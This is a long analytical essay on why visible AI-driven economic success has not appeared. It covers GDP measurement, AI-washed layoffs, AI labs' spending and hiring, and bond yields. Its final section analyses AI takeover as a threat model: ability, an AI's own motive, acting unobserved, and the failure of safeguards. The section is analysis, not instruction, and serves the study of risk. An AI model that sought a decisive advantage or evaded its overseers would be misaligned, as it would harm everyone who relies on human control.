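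That takes 16 years if AI adds half a point a year, and one year if it adds two points. The standard deviation is illustrative, and economists have better methods than watching a single average, but the gap between 16 years and one is too wide for these details to matter much. A year of 2.1% growth is consistent with AI adding nothing or half a point, but not with an industrial revolution measurable in the statistics.

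The modest national figures are weak evidence against the claim that AI is good at bounded tasks, and stronger evidence against the claim that it has already replaced a large share of office workers. Some defenders of AI's capability reject even the stronger inference, because they think the statistics can't measure most of what AI produces.

### Twenty-four times the output for 2.4 times the money

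Korinek and McKelvey (2026) make the best argument for this in *Measuring the AI Economy*. GDP is the value of an economy's final goods and services. It leaves out *intermediate inputs*, the things businesses use up in making what they sell, to avoid counting them twice. When a baker buys flour and sells bread, GDP includes the price of the bread but doesn't add the price of the flour separately.

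Much of the AI that businesses buy is an input to what they sell, like the flour a bakery buys. Suppose a law firm charges a family $1,000 to handle the purchase of a house, and spends $50 of that on AI. A year later, the same $50 buys sixteen times as much AI, but the firm provides the same service and still charges $1,000. GDP doesn't change. Even if statisticians noticed how much better the AI was, they would record more output from the AI company and an equal increase in the law firm's inputs, which would cancel out. The improvement raises GDP only if the family gets more or better service for its money and somebody measures the difference.

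To estimate how much AI output this hides, Korinek and McKelvey used a price index that holds capability constant. It sorts models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each tier, so it falls whenever a cheaper model matches an expensive one. By this measure, the price of a token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year, and a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Adjusting for length reduces the gain to about 16 times (35 divided by 2.2), equivalent to a 94% fall in price.

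They then estimated spending on computing power from the electricity that data centres use, the chips inside them and the cost of renting those chips. It came to $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by more than 140% each year. They assumed that companies use half of this computing power to run models for customers and half to develop new ones. For customers, 2.4 times the spending at 16 times the value per dollar gives about 39 times the output. Development work grew about ninefold, because there was about three times as much computing power and each unit of it achieved nearly three times as much. Averaging the two halves gives

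(39 + 9) / 2 = 24

or growth of about 2,300% a year, while spending grew by about 140%.

Statisticians have seen this pattern before with computer chips, which improved enormously for decades while the chip industry remained a modest part of the economy. But a price that falls by 20–30% a year counts as an outlier in official statistics, and nobody has much experience measuring one that falls by 94%.

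If the whole improvement had passed straight into final goods and services, real GDP would have grown by two percentage points more in 2024 and four more in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound, and say that they don't claim today's headline figures are materially wrong. They are more worried about later years. Better chips and free websites had to pass through people's working hours and attention, which limited how much value the statistics could miss. An AI that could replace the people wouldn't have that limit. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in another job.)

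### Work that never gets a price

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* makes a related argument with simpler examples. It defines "dark output" as value that AI creates but that official statistics miss or badly distort. If a firm replaces a $10,000 outside human-resources service with $10 of AI used in-house, SemiAnalysis calculates that GDP falls by $9,990 even though the same work gets done.

This particular example is wrong, for the reason that Korinek and McKelvey give. The service was an intermediate input, so its price was never counted on its own. The outside company loses $10,000 of sales and the AI company gains $10, but the firm has also cut its costs by $9,990. If it charges its own customers the same as before, that money becomes profit, and

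−$10,000 + $10 + $9,990 = $0

GDP stays the same, but the figures for separate industries change, and those for human-resources companies alone would show a collapse. If the firm instead passes the saving on to its customers, spending falls, but statisticians who measure prices correctly will record cheaper products and no loss of output.

The argument works much better for households. In another of SemiAnalysis's examples, the price of a basic will falls from $150 to 50 cents once AI can draft it. A family isn't a business, so its saving doesn't count as profit that would offset the lawyer's lost sale, and GDP falls by $149.50. The price index may not correct this either. Statisticians ask lawyers what they charge, and if people use AI for simple documents, lawyers are left with the complicated ones and their average price may rise. Official figures would then show fewer legal services at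 higher prices, even though anyone can get a will for almost nothing. National accounts have always had this gap. GDP includes a housekeeper's wages but not the same housework done by a family member.

AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If the price of an academic literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people may order one before every meeting, and GDP counts each one as $2. That is probably too low, but $2,000 would be far too high, because people chose to go without these reviews at that price. The true value is somewhere in between, and can't be determined from what people paid.

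SemiAnalysis also estimates that the tasks current AI could plausibly take over or help with account for $1.5 trillion in labour costs, judging by what companies say they already use it for. It says that this figure measures exposed labour, not missing output, and that most of its evidence points to AI helping workers, not replacing them. It had found no case of a court upholding AI work or of an insurer accepting the risk of AI's mistakes, which it would consider stronger evidence.

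### Where are the better products?

It's hard to believe that gains on this scale are hidden, because businesses don't buy AI for its own sake. If they are getting 24 times as much useful work out of it each year, their customers should eventually notice more goods, cheaper goods or better ones, even if an accounting rule hides the AI used to produce them.

The 2,000% growth rates overstate how much people gained from AI. People used far more AI because it had become so cheap, and most of the extra use was worth much less to them than the 2023 price. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", the value that AI adds if the AI sector is treated as a separate country trading with everyone else. At 2023 prices, it grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025. By Furman's figures the entire American economy is worth about $34 trillion a year, so Americans would have noticed a real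 gain of that size.

The blog Conversable Economist explains this by what buyers want. A price index that holds quality constant measures improvements in what companies can produce, but buyers may value more speed and power only up to a point. A person who wants help with an email gains little when a model that could already write it becomes able to prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey concede most of this, writing that the link between benchmark scores and economic usefulness is uncertain and that people often use an over-powered model for a simple task.

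Work can also pile up before it reaches a customer, as much of programmers' extra code did. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) describes the same problem in the wider economy, where gains on single tasks don't automatically lead to measurable productivity.

A defender can still reply that better products are hard to measure. A doctor who uses AI to take notes may listen more carefully, and a patient would value that, but the bill would be the same. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI's gains seem to come mainly from innovation and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. Statistics measure innovation less accurately than savings. But the survey also found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The measurements may miss something, or the executives may be too optimistic.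 The second explanation is quite likely, given programmers' record of misjudging their own speed.

When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, some economists suspected that GDP was missing the value of the internet. Korinek and McKelvey cite studies that found GDP did miss some of this value, but too little to explain the slowdown. Similarly, economic statistics today probably miss some of what AI does, mostly for households, but not nearly enough to conceal an economic transformation.

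### Value can be hidden, but dominance can't

Even if this estimate is far too low, and AI already gives people several trillion dollars a year in benefits that no statistic records, that wouldn't be a dominant success. A dominant success is visible by definition.

The value that GDP misses also can't explain why no dominant AI-driven success has been seen. It consists mostly of small benefits spread over many people, such as cheap wills and free answers, and the surplus that customers enjoy beyond what they pay. A hundred million people could each gain $1,000 a year, or $100 billion in total, without any firm dominating an industry. People judge dominance by a firm's sales and market share, which don't depend on how statisticians adjust prices for quality, so rivals would know if an AI-run insurer had 80% of the customers.

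Hidden value can help defend a claim about AI's capability when the sceptic points to a lack of growth rather than a lack of giant companies. Someone who says "AI can't be much good, because GDP looks normal" has to assume that AI's benefits would appear in GDP. That assumption is fairly safe for businesses in the long run, but not for households.

### The world without AI

*Attribution* means working out how much of an outcome AI caused. To do it properly, you need to know what would have happened in the same place at the same time if nobody had used AI. Researchers can't observe that, so they have to find a substitute.

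The usual way to estimate what AI did for a firm is to compare it with a similar firm that didn't adopt AI, and this can mislead badly. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a year, and demand would have grown by 6% without AI. One adopts AI and takes four units of sales from the other, so it sells 110 and its rival sells 102. Comparing the two suggests that AI raised sales by eight units. But the adopter gained only four, since it would have sold 106 anyway, and the industry gained nothing, since the total is 212 either way. The comparison can also understate AI's effect if the rival's staff were quietly using AI too, because both firms would have improved.

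National accounts make the problem worse because they have no line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* uses data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, to estimate AI's effect indirectly. In its main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results were less robust when the researchers changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. A before-and-after comparison needs a dividing date, and nobody can say exactly when an industry started using AI.

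The same main model links AI to a shift towards younger workers. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that other studies have found early-career workers suffer most when firms adopt AI. Both findings could be true in different industries, but if researchers can't yet agree on whether AI helps or hurts young workers, they are unlikely to have a reliable figure for its total effect.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

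Many people get their impression of AI's effect on jobs from a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm counts the job cuts that American employers announce and groups them by the reason given. The Irish Times (2026) reported that AI was the most common reason in July 2026, for the fifth month in a row. Employers had by then attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI that year, more than twice the number for all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

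The later figures look strange. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the totals up to November, and CFi.CN gives the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI. Subtracting the earlier totals gives the figures for the months in between.

| Period in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
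| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Models improved throughout the year, so the monthly figure's fall in August and recovery in November don't reflect changes in AI's capability. Some of the swings occur because a few large companies can move the figure a lot. In that case, the count mostly reflects which companies made announcements that month and what they chose to blame.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Investors tend to prefer a company that is adopting new technology to one that hired too many people. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". People call this *AI washing*, a term that first meant falsely claiming to use AI, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*. Human Resources Director's *US firms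 accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that in 2025 employers attributed more than 54,000 cuts to AI and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs, an imbalance that economists find hard to believe.

Even Sam Altman said in February that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He added that some of the displacement was real, but he didn't know the proportions (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no sign in the employment data that AI had caused an upheaval (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*).

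But some of these announcements are worth taking seriously. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, cited AI in November and tied it to long-term plans for how they would do the work. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which CFi.CN attributes to automation. An announcement is better evidence if it names the work a machine will do than if it mentions AI in passing, because outsiders can later check whether a machine does that work. Even if every attribution were correct, though, 142,393 cuts in eleven months would be less than one job in a thousand in a country with about 160 million workers.

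### Credit that AI doesn't get

A count of announced layoffs also misses reductions in hiring due to AI. An employer who would have hired ten graduates, but hires six because AI can do the rest of the work, has no layoffs to announce. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence that AI is affecting early-career workers, although they think most of the change is still to come.

Workers may hide their use of AI too. Human Resources Director notes that many companies forbid staff to put company data into outside models and allow only approved tools, so someone who breaks the rule has a good reason to keep quiet. Employees may also worry that finishing early will bring them more work. If a person uses AI to do an eight-hour job in six hours and spends the other two reading the news, the employer records the same output and hours. Measured productivity doesn't change, although the person produces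 a third more per hour of actual work. If one worker in ten did this, the hidden saving would be 2.5% of all working time, which is more than last year's productivity growth. Nobody has good data on how common it is. The workers would benefit, but the time they saved wouldn't help a sceptic or a defender find a dominant firm, because they would be careful to hide it.

Joint work creates a different problem, because there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a lawyer can draft 10 contracts a week alone and 25 with AI, while the AI alone would produce none that a client could safely sign. Removing the AI would lose 15 contracts, and removing the lawyer would lose all 25. These contributions add up to 40, which is more than the total, so there is no single answer to what percentage of the work the AI did. The firm could advertise that AI helps write every contract, and the lawyer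 could say that none of them would exist without a human, and both claims would be true. On the definition of attribution given above, AI's effect is the 15 additional contracts.

Arguments about mathematics involve the same confusion. Human researchers simplified and strengthened the 3SUM result that Claude discovered, and people at OpenAI chose the problems and moved the agents around. People can reasonably argue about how much credit these humans deserve. But experts had tried for decades without these systems and failed, so one can also reasonably say that the results wouldn't have appeared in 2026 without AI. Those failed attempts nearly provide the missing comparison with what would have happened without AI, which is another reason mathematics gives clearer evidence than business.

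### What the two errors do to the argument

A missing success is weaker evidence against AI's capability when people are less likely to credit AI. For the strong, long-available capability in the earlier table, a missing success lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 26%, assuming a 95% chance that outsiders would recognise AI as the cause. If that chance were only 50%, a true claim would have a 34% chance, down from 65%, of producing a success credited to AI, and the absence of one would lower the claim's probability only to 40%.

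False credit matters mostly when a success seems to have appeared. Suppose companies like to credit AI so much that, even without the capability, the chance of an apparent AI-driven success is 10% rather than 1%. An apparent success then raises the probability of the claim to 87% instead of 98%. The absence of one still lowers it to 28%, almost the same as before. So a defender who cites the first giant AI-built company as evidence should check for false credit, while a sceptic who cites the lack of one should worry mainly about missing credit.

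If a company took over an industry by using AI, AI would probably get the credit, so an even chance seems too pessimistic. Companies are keen to talk about AI, and the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that they increasingly mention it when they discuss productivity with investors. A firm that owed its success to AI would usually have no reason to hide it. Traders do have a reason, and so might a law firm whose clients would ask for a discount. But if a law firm took over its industry, journalists and former employees would soon explain how. For most industries, 0.95 is therefore a sensible estimate of the chance that AI would be credited, which makes premise 4 much safer than premise 3.

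## What the conduct of AI companies and investors shows

An AI company can hide its best model more easily than it can hide whom it hires, what it sells and how much it spends. Some sceptics therefore look at how companies behave instead of at the lack of results. They argue that a lab that had overwhelmingly powerful AI, or was about to build it, wouldn't bother with many of the things AI labs do.

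*If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, which appeared in early 2026, lists 14 arguments of this kind. Seven concern OpenAI. The company sells ads, allows adult content, takes a fee on purchases made through ChatGPT, wants a share of the income from discoveries made with its models, buys small companies, and uses computing power for cartoon-style pictures and a video app. Its employees also sell their shares. Anthropic advertises a dozen jobs for programmers, doesn't let subscribers use their cheap plans in an outside coding tool, and was rumoured to have hired lawyers for a stock-market listing, which took place that November. The remaining arguments are that Google supplies AI chips to its rival Anthropic, that Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to found a lab with much less money, that Mira Murati and John Schulman did the same, and that President Trump allows sales of advanced chips to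 China.

The essay goes a bit far in calling this way of reasoning a fallacy. As it also points out, people learned to ignore what technology executives say because so much of it was wrong. Elon Musk spent ten years announcing that self-driving cars were imminent, and the investor Vinod Khosla said in 2017 that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. It is sensible to watch what such people do instead, but their actions are evidence only if they would have acted differently had the AI been closer or further away.

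### Shares, job adverts and ads

The conduct of AI companies and investors might be evidence of what insiders believe, whether those beliefs are true, or what insiders would do if they were true. People who use the list tend not to distinguish between these.

An employee who sells shares may be revealing a belief. Suppose all of an employee's savings are in company shares, which have a 50% chance of becoming worth ten times as much and a 50% chance of becoming worthless. On average that is a fivefold return, but losing everything would be a disaster. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing risky bets, recommends keeping only

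0.5 − 0.5/9 ≈ 0.44

of the savings in the shares, where 9 is the profit on each dollar if things go well. So this optimist should sell more than half. A colleague who puts the chance of success at 20% should keep about 11%. The fact that OpenAI employees sell some shares therefore shows very little about what they expect. How much they sell would show more.

Anthropic's job adverts are better evidence, and they bear on the AI itself. Anthropic gets its own models before anyone else and has strong reasons to use them, so if they could do a programmer's whole job, it would hardly need to hire programmers. Its adverts for programmers are good evidence that the models of early 2026 couldn't. This is consistent with what Amodei told Patel in February 2026, which was that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. At 20%, 100 programmers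 do the work of 120, and a company whose revenue is growing tenfold a year needs more than that. The adverts are weak evidence about the following years, though, because a programmer who will be useful for 18 months is worth hiring even if AI takes over the job afterwards.

Whether selling ads counts against a lab's claims about AI depends mostly on what the lab would do if those claims were true. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* argues that it would sell ads anyway, as insurance in case AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Putting a couple of hundred engineers on such products costs little by the standards of an AI lab. Suppose the ads cost $200 million a year to run and would bring in $10 billion a year if AI stays ordinary. They are then worth running as long as the chance of that outcome is above 2%, so even a lab that is 95% sure of building a superintelligence should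 sell them.

The essay also argues that labs need ordinary products to raise money. A lab may hope to patent 100 drugs invented by a superintelligence, but investors wouldn't believe that plan, so the lab promises them a cut of online shopping instead. A year later the lab has to deliver, or investors will doubt its other promises. This explanation sounds plausible, and going public is consistent with it, since the labs need enormous sums. But the essay acknowledges that much of its account has no sources.

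The video app is harder to explain as an inexpensive precaution, because it uses computing power that the labs are short of and could use for research. But a lab that used all its computing power for research would soon have no customers and no way to pay for next year's computers. I would expect a lab close to superintelligence to cut back on entertainment, but not necessarily to stop.

Critics can also make this kind of argument unfalsifiable. The essay faults some of them for treating hiring as proof that AI doesn't work, and cost-cutting as proof that the company is in trouble. Hiring can lower the probability that a lab's AI is very capable only if not hiring would raise that probability.

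### Teaching models to use Excel

Patel has a better argument, because it concerns something labs spend heavily on to improve their models. They pay an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they use. Patel therefore argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

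Some people who expect very fast progress reply that the labs need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn properly. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also notes that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the labs must be teaching that skill for some other reason.

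The other reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can teach in advance.

When Patel put the puzzle to him, Amodei answered that training on a wide enough variety of tasks will produce general ability, so models don't have to be taught every skill. He compared this with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks practice environments are broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other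 tasks. He also doubts that models need to learn on the job as people do. A model can already take in about a million words or word fragments at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and he thinks that this plus broad training might be enough.

Patel's dilemma also leaves out timing. Suppose a set of office environments costs $50 million and adds $10 million a month to a lab's sales, so that it pays for itself in five months. A lab that expected models to learn office tasks on their own in a year would still buy it, and make $70 million. So the spending is fairly good evidence that the labs didn't expect human-like learners within a few months, but little evidence about whether they expected them in two years.

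Amodei's explanation and Patel's predict the same purchases, so the purchases can't settle which is right. A better test is whether training a model on one kind of office work makes it better at others. Amodei said he already saw substantial improvement spread from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. Apart from wars and other disasters, most of the doubt he described was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

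### Why a believer doesn't buy every chip

Patel asked why Anthropic doesn't buy as much computing power as it can if Amodei expects a country of geniuses within a few years. He said he would happily spend $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. If existing companies didn't want to hire the geniuses, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies.

Amodei replied that a lab has to order data centres one or two years before it uses them. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so the company could commit in advance to buying $1 trillion a year of computing power from then on. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. At fivefold growth, which would still be extraordinary, revenue would be $250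 billion, a quarter of the bill.

An example shows how caution can go with great confidence. Suppose a modest order makes a lab worth 100 units if the revenue arrives on time and 90 if it arrives a year late. A huge order lets it serve more customers and makes it worth 120 if the revenue is on time, but bankrupts it if the revenue is late. A lab that is 80% sure of being on time should expect

huge order: 0.8 × 120 = 96

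modest order: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

The lab should place the modest order, even though it thinks the huge one would probably pay off. The huge order is the better choice only if the lab is more than 82% sure that it would. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years at about 50%, and was less certain about when the revenue would follow. At 50%, the huge order would be better only if its success made the lab worth more than 190 units, nearly twice as much as the modest order would. His 90% confidence about the next ten years doesn't justify the huge order, because a lab that went bankrupt in 2028 would gain nothing if his prediction came true in 2031.

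The result changes if the first lab to succeed takes everything. The huge order might then be worth 1,000 units, and a lab should place it even at 10% confidence. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* says that all the lab leaders believe they are in such a race, but Amodei told Patel he expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing. Anthropic's cautious spending fits his description better, which is some evidence that the company didn't expect a single winner within a couple of years.

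Anthropic's caution turned out to be expensive. Its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by November 2026, not far below the tenfold path, and it had to buy extra computing power at short notice and high prices. That doesn't show that Amodei's decision was wrong when he made it.

Other companies have spent more freely. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Amodei roughly estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. So the industry as a whole may soon spend as much as Patel thinks a believer should.

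Heavy spending on AI is limited evidence of its capability, because it shows that executives expect a lot of demand, and they could be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that the investment could become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

### What interest rates should do

Investors risk their own money, and most of them have no AI to sell. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used the bond market to ask whether they expect transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.)

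If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers must offer a higher *real interest rate*, the return above inflation, to attract lenders. But in early 2023 real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong.

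A simplified version of the standard model makes the real rate roughly

r = δ + p + γ × g

where δ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings irrelevant, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no such event, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance of extinction every year, it is 8%. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, point out that unlimited abundance would make savings irrelevant too, so bond prices can't distinguish "doom" from "bliss".

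These examples assume that everyone is sure of what will happen. Suppose instead that growth will be 2% for ten years, after which it has a probability q of jumping to 10% and otherwise stays at 2%. Total growth over 30 years is then 0.6 without the jump and 2.2 with it, and a 30-year bond pays

r = 1% − (1/30) × ln[(1 − q) × e^(−0.6) + q × e^(−2.2)]

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
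| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive economic growth barely changes long-term interest rates. A dollar in 30 years would be worth about five times as much to people if growth stays slow as it would if growth explodes, so lenders mostly consider the slow case. Low rates are good evidence that investors weren't close to certain of transformative AI, but they are consistent with investors giving it a modest chance.

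### Objections to reading rates this way

The post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that an investor who expects transformative AI soon has no good way to profit from betting on it. The bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that a bit more makes no difference. The sensible response is to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. A comment on a related post by Chow and colleagues adds that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. I find this convincing. It means interest rates reflect what ordinary savers and pension funds expect, and a few well-informed people may not be able to correct those rates.

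Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues, by contrast, that expectations should strongly affect interest rates. In the model, the richer a household is when transformative AI arrives, the more AI labour it controls. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If the model is right, the absence of such rates is strong evidence that people don't expect transformative AI soon. But few households seem to be planning for such a competition.

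Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving can depend on the kind of growth. If AI is going to produce a cure for ageing in 2040, for instance, people might save more now to afford it.

Interest rates depend on AI's effects, and only indirectly on its abilities. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, yet expect annual growth of about 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years. In the simple formula, that gives a real interest rate of 5–6%, not 11%. Someone who shares their view can't treat the lack of double-digit interest rates as evidence that AI is weak.

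### What bonds and shares have done

Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. Yields should have risen if investors saw each new model as bringing transformative AI closer. Taken literally, the fall means that investors responded to new models by expecting slower growth, or by thinking catastrophe and extreme abundance less likely.

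Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the test with 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 around open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero. News about capability probably didn't cause these movements, because the two kinds of model use similar technology and Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the bond market's responses to strong and weak models.

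The low rates that started the debate have since risen. American 30-year real yields were around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Most of the rise in ten-year yields since February came from real rates, not expected inflation (Chinn, 2026, *Is It Real?*). Real yields should rise if investors are starting to expect transformative AI, and a strategist at JPMorgan's private bank has suggested that investors expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

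Higher yields could also have more ordinary explanations. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and lenders want higher returns to absorb the new debt. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 large bond issues by five technology companies. On the days the companies announced these issues, the ten-year government yield rose by about 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, mostly because real yields rose. This effect comes from spending on AI and would occur even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

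Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, not AI, for pushing up long-term yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, Brooks argues, the yields investors expect on ten-year bonds bought a decade from now should have fallen too, and they didn't. But one week is limited evidence, and other episodes point the other way. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, describes how an AI scare on October 15 lowered the ten-year yield by 0.09 points despite two bad inflation reports. Even that is ambiguous, since frightened investors often move from shares to government bonds whatever they think about long-term growth.

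Yields of about 3% are hard to interpret as a forecast of transformative AI, because they were about that high 18 years ago, when hardly anyone expected it. They also move a lot for other reasons. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days that November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In the example, a 10% chance of explosive growth raised the 30-year rate by about the same amount.

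Share prices are an even worse guide to AI's capability. As Andrews and Farboodi note, an AI company could make a fortune by doing workers' jobs for slightly less money, without speeding up growth much. AI could also transform the economy while most of the gain went to customers because of competition. Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day of trading, weeks after AI shares in general had fallen. Investors had changed their minds about regulation and profits, but the models could do the same work as before.

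## Why there has been no AI takeover

Some people who doubt the dangers of AI apply the sceptic's argument to AI takeover. They say that others have warned for years that AI could seize power, and it hasn't, so the systems must be far too weak to do it. In a takeover, an AI could take control against everyone's will, or a small group of people could take control using an AI that obeys them.

A takeover would require what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or other resources large enough for complete world domination. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has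 to withstand every later attack. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

The lack of an AI takeover is much weaker evidence about AI's capability than a lack of billion-dollar companies built with AI would be. Thousands of founders are trying to build such a company, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet tried to conquer the world with AI. A takeover also wouldn't need willing customers, as a company does, but it would meet stronger opposition. A company's rivals mostly respond by improving their own products, whereas almost everyone who controls an army or could cut the AI's power would try to stop a takeover.

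### Four different factors

Adoption and capture have little to do with seizing power, so the four links need replacing. A takeover requires:

1. sufficient ability;
2. a motive of the AI's own, or an instruction from someone who controls it;
3. an opportunity, such as access to the internet and time to act unobserved;
4. the failure of safeguards and opponents.

As with the four links, the chance of a takeover is the product of these probabilities. The absence of a takeover is evidence that the product is small, but it can't show which factor makes it small.

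Suppose someone considers five situations equally likely. In the first, all four factors have a probability of 0.8, so the chance of a takeover by now was 0.8⁴, or 41%. In each of the other four, a different factor has a probability of 0.05, which cuts the chance to 2.6%. When no takeover happens, the probability of the first situation falls from 20% to 13%, and the probability of each of the others rises from 20% to just under 22%. The situation where the AI probably lacks the ability therefore becomes more likely by exactly as much as the one where it probably lacks a motive. Ability is high in four of the five situations, and their combined probability falls only from 80% to 78%.

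A similar question arises about the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to rule the world. It may have been unable to, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses, or it may have been able to but not wanted to. The absence of an American world empire doesn't show which explanation is right.

According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that much of what holds people back from using such an advantage wouldn't apply to an AI. For example, people are wary of betting everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. An AI that valued twice the resources exactly twice as much would accept that bet at anything better than even odds. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would be as cautious as a government, but it doesn't show that any existing AI has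 such a goal.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers the case where one actor uses a more advanced AI to disempower its opponents. The second factor is easy to satisfy here, because plenty of people have wanted power and an obedient AI needs no motive of its own. The fourth is harder to satisfy while several labs are within months of each other, because a group that tried this would face opponents with nearly equal AI, as well as its own colleagues and the police. The lack of such a takeover may therefore reflect the best lab's short lead more than any weakness in its models.

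However, a short lead could matter more if progress speeds up. If ability doubles once a year, a lab six months ahead has a model 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as the length of tasks AI can finish has, the same lead makes its model 3.2 times as capable.

### The threshold problem

Commercial success comes in degrees. A model that can do a tenth of an office job can still bring in revenue, so people can follow AI's progress in sales figures long before it replaces any workers. A takeover, by contrast, might be impossible until an AI is extremely capable, and then suddenly become possible.

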